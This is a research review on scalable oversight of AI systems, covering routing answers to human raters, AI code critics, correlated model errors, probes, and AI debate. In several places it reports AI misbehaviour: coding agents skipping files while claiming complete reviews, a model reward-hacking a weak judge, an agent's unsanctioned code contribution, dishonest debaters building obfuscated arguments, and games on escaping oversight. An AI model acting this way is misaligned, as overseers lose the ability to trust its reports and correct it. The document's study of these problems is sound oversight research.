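The clearest example involved instructions for household robots, some of which should be refused. On one group of tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. This is direct evidence against the claim that people cannot see the errors that matter. But routing lost most of this advantage, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time to 39 unsafe instructions that people had judged correctly. Its confidence on those was therefore at the maximum, and the router chose its answer.

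### Why fact-checking went better

The findings of Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues differ less than their overall results suggest. Three of the four items that Xu and colleagues gained by routing came from FACTS Search. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost the same gain as Jain and colleagues found on a similar task. Sonnet's accuracy on factual questions from the same source also rose, from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%, when Shi and colleagues routed some of the questions to unaided people.

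Fact-checking suits routing because raters can search for evidence that the AI missed or misread, so they have a good chance of doing better when the AI is unsure. People did better on the sentences the AI was unsure about in Jain's study, and on the 20 such items from FACTS Search, where they were right on nine and the AI on six. But across all 122 doubtful items in Xu's test, people were right on 43 and the AI on 46, so sending all of those items to people would have lowered accuracy.

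The kind of question also matters. Jain's raters effectively had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong verdict was right. Many of Xu's questions were more like open-ended diagnoses, where a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still be wrong. Jain's AI also had a smaller lead over people than Xu's did, 7 points compared with 19.

The benefit may disappear as models improve. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash alone answered 89.2% of the factual questions correctly, and sending some of them to unaided people raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

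These results cannot show that routing is useless on other tasks. Xu and colleagues based the size of their study on Jain's larger effect, and estimate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points. They tested one small model, which may have seen some of the public datasets in training. Shi's models were newer, but the raters were again lay people.

Experts might catch more errors, especially on graduate-level science, but none of the three studies tested them. Expertise alone may not be enough, since individual physicians in Zöller's data missed 70% of the cases that the best model missed. Lay raters here missed almost the same share of GPT-5-mini's errors, 71%, though the tasks were very different.

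## AI critics as tools for human reviewers

A reviewer may recognise an error they would have missed on their own once somebody points it out. AI developers therefore train critics, models that read another model's answer and describe what is wrong with it. Jain's lay raters did worse on cases where the AI was wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, but a good criticism gives the reviewer something specific to check, such as a line of code and an input that would make the program fail.

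Code review is the best-developed case. A colleague usually reads and comments on a programmer's proposed change, known as a pull request, before it becomes part of a shared program. Running the program can often show whether a comment is right, so critics are easier to judge here than in most other work.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise answers containing code by quoting passages and commenting on each. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT had written a check that the file's location began with those characters, which would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this mistake but exaggerated some other problems in the same program.

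OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the critic learned from people's ratings of critiques. But people cannot rate a critique reliably if they do not know what is wrong with the code. OpenAI's solution was to plant bugs:

1. A contractor added a subtle bug to a model's answer and described it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor tried the bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
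3. The contractor rated several AI critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they mentioned the bug.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained the critic to earn high rewards.
5. For each new answer, a search procedure generated 28 critiques and picked one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised.

A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which identified more real bugs but also included more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of the two would be best.

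Planting bugs worked much better than training on unaltered code alone, where contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

### What the critic added to human review

The tests used two sets of bugs, one inserted by contractors and one of natural errors that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and took about 50 minutes per review.

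CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On natural errors, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's over a contractor's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments over critiques by contractors working alone 60% of the time.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT covered more of the serious problems than contractors alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms, so the teams invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone, though still more than contractors alone.

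McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Unfamiliar software libraries mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least. The critic therefore helped largely by being thorough, which people could in principle do themselves.

Neither set of bugs can measure shared blind spots, because a person already knew about every bug in both. OpenAI came closer to measuring them when it ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a contractor who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore seems to have exposed errors that two people would have missed. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, since the 24%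 covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and a convincing invented fault can also lower a rating.

The critic was least useful on difficult problems, where people most needed help. In one experiment, contractors saw two programs for a difficult competition problem, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so OpenAI had to generate many attempts to get a correct program, but the critic had only one attempt at reviewing each program. More computing power might have helped the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not test this in any depth.

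### AI code review in daily use

AI code review has since become routine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that coding agents produce more code than people can thoroughly check. OpenAI's newer reviewer can search a whole project and run code. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that it reviewed every pull request inside the company and that more than 80% of programmers' reactions were positive.

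These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they do not measure how many bugs the AI reviewer misses. OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms, even though it then misses more real bugs. That is reasonable, because programmers stop reading comments from a tool that is often wrong. But it makes a review with no comments weaker evidence that the code is sound, and Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

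Human reviewers are commenting on less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes made with AI and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers are writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. AI-written code tends to be wordier, so the lower comment rate doesn't prove that they read less carefully. But people also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points.

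AI reviewers do not clearly fill the gap. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier research in which most pull requests by agents received no review, and AI reviewers commented more on style than on deeper problems. It also notes that studies of the same data disagree about basic matters such as whether agents' changes are larger than people's. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers complained of missed problems, too many comments, and wrong advice from AI that had not considered code outside the pull request. The last problem is partly fixable, since OpenAI's reviewer did much better when it could see the whole project.

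Human review still stops some dangerous changes. In July 2026, after a student's warning, a human maintainer stopped an unsanctioned code contribution from an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

A controlled experiment shows more precisely where human checking fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions stated that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

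Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for their confidence that the code met every requirement.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
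| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Most participants who failed never ran a test aimed at any particular requirement.

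This gives some support to the reply that better tools can repair human review. Most participants could probably have understood the refund problem if a critic had mentioned it, so they needed a suggestion about what to test rather than greater ability. They also improved after seeing their results from the first three tasks, fixing 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although their confidence hardly changed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

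But the participants already had an AI tool to consult, and some asked the agent to check its own code or handle unusual cases. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that such requests can look like verification without adding an independent judgement. The researchers used short tasks and planted the defects themselves, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about ordinary programming. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

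### Critics that repeat the author's mistakes

OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are parts of the same Codex model, according to Trębacz. One objection is that a reviewer built like the generator will share its blind spots. A programmer might then see clean code, passing checks and an approving AI review that all reflect the same misunderstanding.

Measuring this is harder than counting how often two models agree, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

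**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

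Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Mistakes in the answer keys could contribute, because they make all accurate models appear wrong in the same way.

In the same study, nine models judged other models' answers without a reference solution. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

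Kim, Garg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing pairs of models on only the questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Across 349 models on a second set, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also shared errors across companies and designs.

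An AI critic that reaches the same wrong answer as the model it reviews will approve that answer. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason.

Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the evidence from code is less clear. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways when writing programs. A company cannot assume that a better critic will share more of its coding agent's blind spots, or that a critic from another company will share few of them.

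### Reading a model's activations

A model's internal activity sometimes contains information missing from its answers, so a tool that reads this activity might catch errors that different models' answers share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models and five sets of true and false claims. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the outputs of probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

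They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both readers accept, where a reader is either a model's answer or a probe. This is a kind of joint failure, so it equals the rate expected from independent errors plus the covariance of failure. Splitting it this way separates the benefit of better readers from the benefit of more independent ones:

| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
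| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes cut false agreement by almost a third, but nearly all of the gain came from greater accuracy. Their errors were no more independent than those of the answers. The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the yes-or-no answers did not. (The figures for answers include an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. Without it, their false agreement was 30.2%.)

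Pairing models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it did not fall. On average, a second probe disagreed with the better probe on only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, both must be wrong about one of the claims. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% was. But a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards never contradicts itself, so this method misses the stable misunderstandings that would worry a reviewer most.

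Gorbett and colleagues found that a more accurate reader was best at finding errors that two weaker readers shared. This supports using the strongest available critic rather than a merely different one. The finding is less helpful when the strongest available model wrote the code.

### When a similar critic still helps

A critic can share many of the author's errors and still be useful if it catches errors that the human reviewer misses. In Knight and Leveson's examples, programmers often shared misunderstandings but rarely made the same slips. A critic from the same model as the author may likewise notice a wrong variable or a forgotten case, even if it misreads the requirements as the author did.

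Suppose an agent's code contains 60 slips and 40 misunderstandings. The reviewer catches 50% of the slips and 25% of the misunderstandings. The critic catches 80% of the slips but 5% of the misunderstandings. A set of tests catches 40% of each. Within each kind of error, the checks fail independently, and the reviewer acts on every correct warning.

| Checks | Slips that get through | Misunderstandings that get through | Total |
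|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Person and critic | 6 | 28.5 | 34.5 |
| Person and two similar critics | 1.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Person, critic and tests | 3.6 | 17.1 | 20.7 |

The critic removes almost half of the errors that would otherwise get through, so it is worth using even though it resembles the author. But most of the remaining errors are misunderstandings, and a second similar critic barely reduces them. Tests are a better addition than a second critic because they catch errors the first critic misses, even though they catch fewer errors overall than it does (40 against 50).

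Now suppose the reviewer begins to trust the critic and stops looking for misunderstandings. With only the person and the critic checking, 38 misunderstandings get through, up from 30 without the critic. The total is still lower, at 44, so a company that counted only the total would see an improvement. But if misunderstandings do the most harm, the critic could have made the software more dangerous.

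There is some evidence that related models do not share every blind spot. Besides its GPT-4 critics, OpenAI trained other GPT-4 models to judge whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these other models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

Agents also fail to use evidence they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to classify the failures. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A fresh critic might notice such evidence even if it were the same model, because it would not have spent the run pursuing the mistaken plan.

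An AI critic would still have to do the checking. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and usually either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. They also cite Kraishan's finding that agents flagged an explicit error from a faulty tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. People in the coding experiment similarly noticed failed checks far more reliably than silent defects.

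### Running the program

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the input includes a refund, a program that ignores refunds will give the wrong balance, however convincing its code looks to a person or an AI critic. In OpenAI's competition experiment, tests could identify the right program even when contractors with AI critiques struggled to.

Tests miss errors for other reasons. Someone has to choose the inputs, and the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks because those checks covered too little. Someone also has to decide the correct result. If an agent wrongly believes that refunds do not affect the balance, it may write a test that expects a balance of $100 after a $100 charge and a $100 refund. A program with the same mistake will then pass. Training can also select programs that pass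 weak tests, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests.

A reviewer can reduce this risk by working out a few expected results from the requirements before reading the code or the agent's tests. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't cover whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tested that case, and found the defect. An AI critic can also suggest such cases, as long as the reviewer decides what the answers should be. Formal proof checking can cover every possible input, but someone must still state the requirement correctly.

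## Debate and splitting hard judgements into easier ones

A reviewer who cannot judge an AI system's whole answer may still be able to judge each step that leads to it, just as an accountant can check that a company's figures add up without knowing how the company makes its products. If so, people could review systems far more capable than themselves, as long as somebody can split each hard judgement into easy ones.

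### Splitting a question into a tree

Suppose an AI system reports that there are 32 prime numbers below 128. The reviewer can tell whether a small number is prime but does not know the total. So the reviewer splits the question in two, asking how many primes lie between 0 and 63 and how many between 64 and 127. The reviewer keeps splitting each question in two until, after seven rounds, every question is about a single number. The questions form a tree, with the original one at the top and 128 easy ones at the bottom. The reviewer answers the easy ones, adds up the results and gets 31, so the system was wrong.

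Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones is called decomposition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits the research organisation Ought with a version called "factored cognition", in which a person splits a task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Most questions don't split as neatly as counting primes does. Whether a drug is safe for a patient depends on the dose, the patient's allergies and any other medicines. Each of these raises smaller questions, and the list may be incomplete.

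Large trees also require a huge number of judgements. Splitting every question in two for 20 rounds produces about a million questions at the bottom. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described a way to hand most of them to machines. Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then let the person pass subtasks of a larger problem to that model. They train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and repeat the process. But a model that imitates a reviewer well will also imitate the reviewer's blind spots.

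False alarms add up too. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps will reject about 63% of correct 100-step answers, if the mistakes are independent.

### How debate finds the disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to avoid checking the whole tree. Two AI models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

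One of their examples is a dispute about counting primes, which also works with small numbers. Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they reach a single number:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
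| 0–127 | 32 | 31 |
| 64–127 | 14 | 13 |
| 64–95 | 7 | 6 |
| 80–95 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–95 | 2 | 1 |
| 88–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's figures have to add up at every split, so her extra prime must be in one of the two halves. Bob follows it down to 91, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. The judge checks seven additions and one number instead of 128 numbers. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute about the primes below a billion would take 30 splits.

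Debate can also settle questions that aren't about numbers. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska, because good debaters go straight to the deciding point. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali has already proved better than Alaska, her original answer.

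All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

Debate is clearly better than ordinary review at catching omissions. If an AI system overlooks something in hours of police video, an opponent that has searched the same video can tell the judge where to look.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. Once the model has learned to give answers that survive debate, it can answer questions without a debate. Nobody checks those answers, so debate can serve as a final safeguard only if each output that matters gets its own debate.

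### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. They replace the human judge with a fast program, H. Its running time may grow with the length of the question as a polynomial such as n², but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The more the debaters are allowed to say, the harder the questions that H can settle:

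| What H does with question q | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H accepts q | P |
| Checks one proposed solution x | Some x makes H accept | NP |
| Hears one argument x and one reply y | Some x makes H accept whatever the reply y | Σ₂P |
| Hears a debate whose number of turns grows as a polynomial | The same pattern continues, turn by turn | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limited number of turns and counting the primes in a range far too large to search. In theory, a judge who can only check whether a single number is prime could therefore settle a dispute about how many primes such a range contains.

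The theorem requires both debaters to have unlimited computing power and to play perfectly. It also requires a judge who never makes a mistake on the last step, and a question that breaks down into steps this judge can check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The assumption of unlimited computing power is especially unrealistic. Bob can pick the right half only if he knows which half contains the lie, and for numbers with hundreds of digits, no practical method of counting primes would tell him. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*,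 that argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own calculation is short. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, but this doesn't save the debaters any time.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they found while testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

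Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of them must be true for her conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong, but not which step is false. He can honestly say only that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the false one. If he picks one at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the judge will find nothing wrong with it and Alice will win.

Suppose instead that Alice's argument is sound and Bob is lying. He can still make the same claim, that the argument contains a mistake he cannot find. A judge who at first considers the two situations equally likely, and then checks 100 steps without finding a mistake, should still think there is a 47% chance that the argument is wrong. The judge would have to check all 1,000 steps to be sure, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

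Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests prove that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this trick. They had more trouble with physics, where they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, including one about icebergs.

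A dishonest debater can use this method without knowing where the mistake is. The debater supports a doubtful answer with a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then keeps defending each new claim in the same way. The resulting argument looks much like an honest one, because honest arguments about physics are also long. In two examples, Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the honest argument and already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step for the honest side to win, which the two thought was probably too much to ask.

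Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts often know things for reasons they cannot lay out step by step. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients might be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to prove it to a layperson. A reviewer who accepts only what can be checked in small steps would have to reject this doctor's opinion. They conclude that debate is reliable only for arguments short enough that random checks would find a mistake, or robust enough to still hold despite a few mistakes.

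### A debater who estimates probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the "prover", splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the "estimator", says how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim. In the last round, Alice and Bob compare his probability with a human judgement. Throughout the debate, Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and larger errors earn her more.

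This works well against the argument with one false step in 1,000. Bob says that one of the steps is false and that each is 99.9% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she cannot find a probability that is far off, and she earns almost nothing. (The proof assumes that each split produces only a few smaller claims, so a real debate would need several rounds to reach 1,000 steps.)

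But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all 1,000 steps are true, he can still say that each is 99.9% likely and that one must be false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only a tenth of a percentage point off on each step, so Alice again earns almost nothing.

The protocol can therefore reward a true argument only if small doubts about its steps add up to no more than a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and define it with a number, ρ. If each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

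**probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε**

For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true, ρ is 1,000. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong could be as high as 100%. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 4. If each study has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim is wrong is at most 0.4%.

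The original proof defined stability incorrectly, a mistake that three additional authors found and corrected for a revision in July 2026. In the corrected version, Bob can beat false arguments whether or not they are stable. The protocol needs stability only for true arguments to win, so it errs on the side of rejecting outputs. That is the right way for a safeguard to err, but it could reject a lot of good work, such as mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step can ruin.

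The guarantee is also about averages. It shows that training rewards Alice for answering correctly on nearly all questions, but the judge could still reach the wrong verdict in any particular debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

### Experiments in which the judge could not read the text

Many debate experiments give the debaters information that the judge lacks. This is easy to arrange, but the argument against human review concerns a different problem. A reviewer with a shared blind spot may have all the evidence and still not recognise the error.

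In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two competing debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not fake the pixels they revealed.

The first results with people were disappointing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Some also saw short quotations from the story, and others saw the quotations plus one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Workers were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments. Jain's lay raters also benefited from quotations but not from the AI's reasoning.

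The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time, 16 judges who had done well in a trial had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

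*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with similar stories. The judges could not read the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

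Many of the remaining mistakes looked fixable. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of them, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%. But when GPT-4 served as both the debaters and the adviser, debate did no better than a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving for a difference to show.

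Newer models did better. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). But another team found that year that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly.

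In all these experiments, a judge with enough time could have found the answer by reading the whole text. The debaters helped by pointing to the right passage, and people can usually recognise decisive evidence about a short story when they see it. These results are good evidence that debate could help a busy reviewer with a long case file, but much weaker evidence that it could help with errors the reviewer would miss even after reading everything.

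### Experiments in which the judge lacked the expertise

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in ability. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about scientific and technical subjects that few of them were likely to know, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". The debaters and the single adviser were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers hid no text from the judges. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

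| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Voted in groups after reading a debate, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped the judges, but a single adviser did not. However, each question had only two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the judges in the first row started well below that. A debate that only confused them could have raised their accuracy to about 50%. After the debates, 53 of these 92 judges were right, which is too few to rule out guessing. Across both rows, about 61% of judges were right after reading a debate, which is better than chance, but a quarter of those who were at least 85% confident were wrong. The group votes were more accurate, although the discussions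 did not improve them.

Even this did not test ability alone, because the judges lacked knowledge that any expert could have given them. But the argument against human review is also about errors that experts miss.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The adviser was also more likely than debate to make people with mainstream views more confident in a wrong answer (20.0% against 9.9%).

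Researchers can widen the gap in ability between the judge and the model being judged by using a weak AI model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model deciding whether its solutions were right. Without an opponent, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. The two-point gain is small, but it is valuable to keep training from favouring errors that the judge misses.

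### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each model's general ability on the chess Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten times out of eleven.

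The researchers fitted curves to the results and used them to predict how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if it could proceed in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
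| Preventing an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate hardly helps the judge. Debate has by far the highest predicted success rate of the four games, but that rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, while a random player would almost never win the other three. In all four games, predicted success generally falls as the gap grows.

In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. If that continues, better AI judges could keep up with better debaters, but human judges do not improve with each new generation of models.

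Changing the debate format may help weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This approach beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest AI judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. Judges may find it easier to follow two advisers working towards agreement than to decide between two skilled opponents, but the advisers may agree on a mistake they share.

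### Errors that survive a debate

Two debaters who share a blind spot will not expose it. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both sides, and so did Kenton and colleagues. Competition rewards a model for revealing flaws it can detect, but cannot help it find those it can't detect. Using different models may help, although AI critics from different companies also make many of the same errors.

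Some errors are visible only when the parts are considered together. Suppose an employee steals money through 200 small payments, each with a valid receipt. A reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve them all. Debate is better than simple decomposition here, because an opponent can point out that all the payments went to companies with the same owner. But the opponent has to notice the pattern, and the judge has to understand why it matters. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem when debaters made true statements that were misleading as a group. They solved it by letting the opponent dispute whether the statements, taken together, supported the answer, but that dispute may be as hard to judge as the original question.

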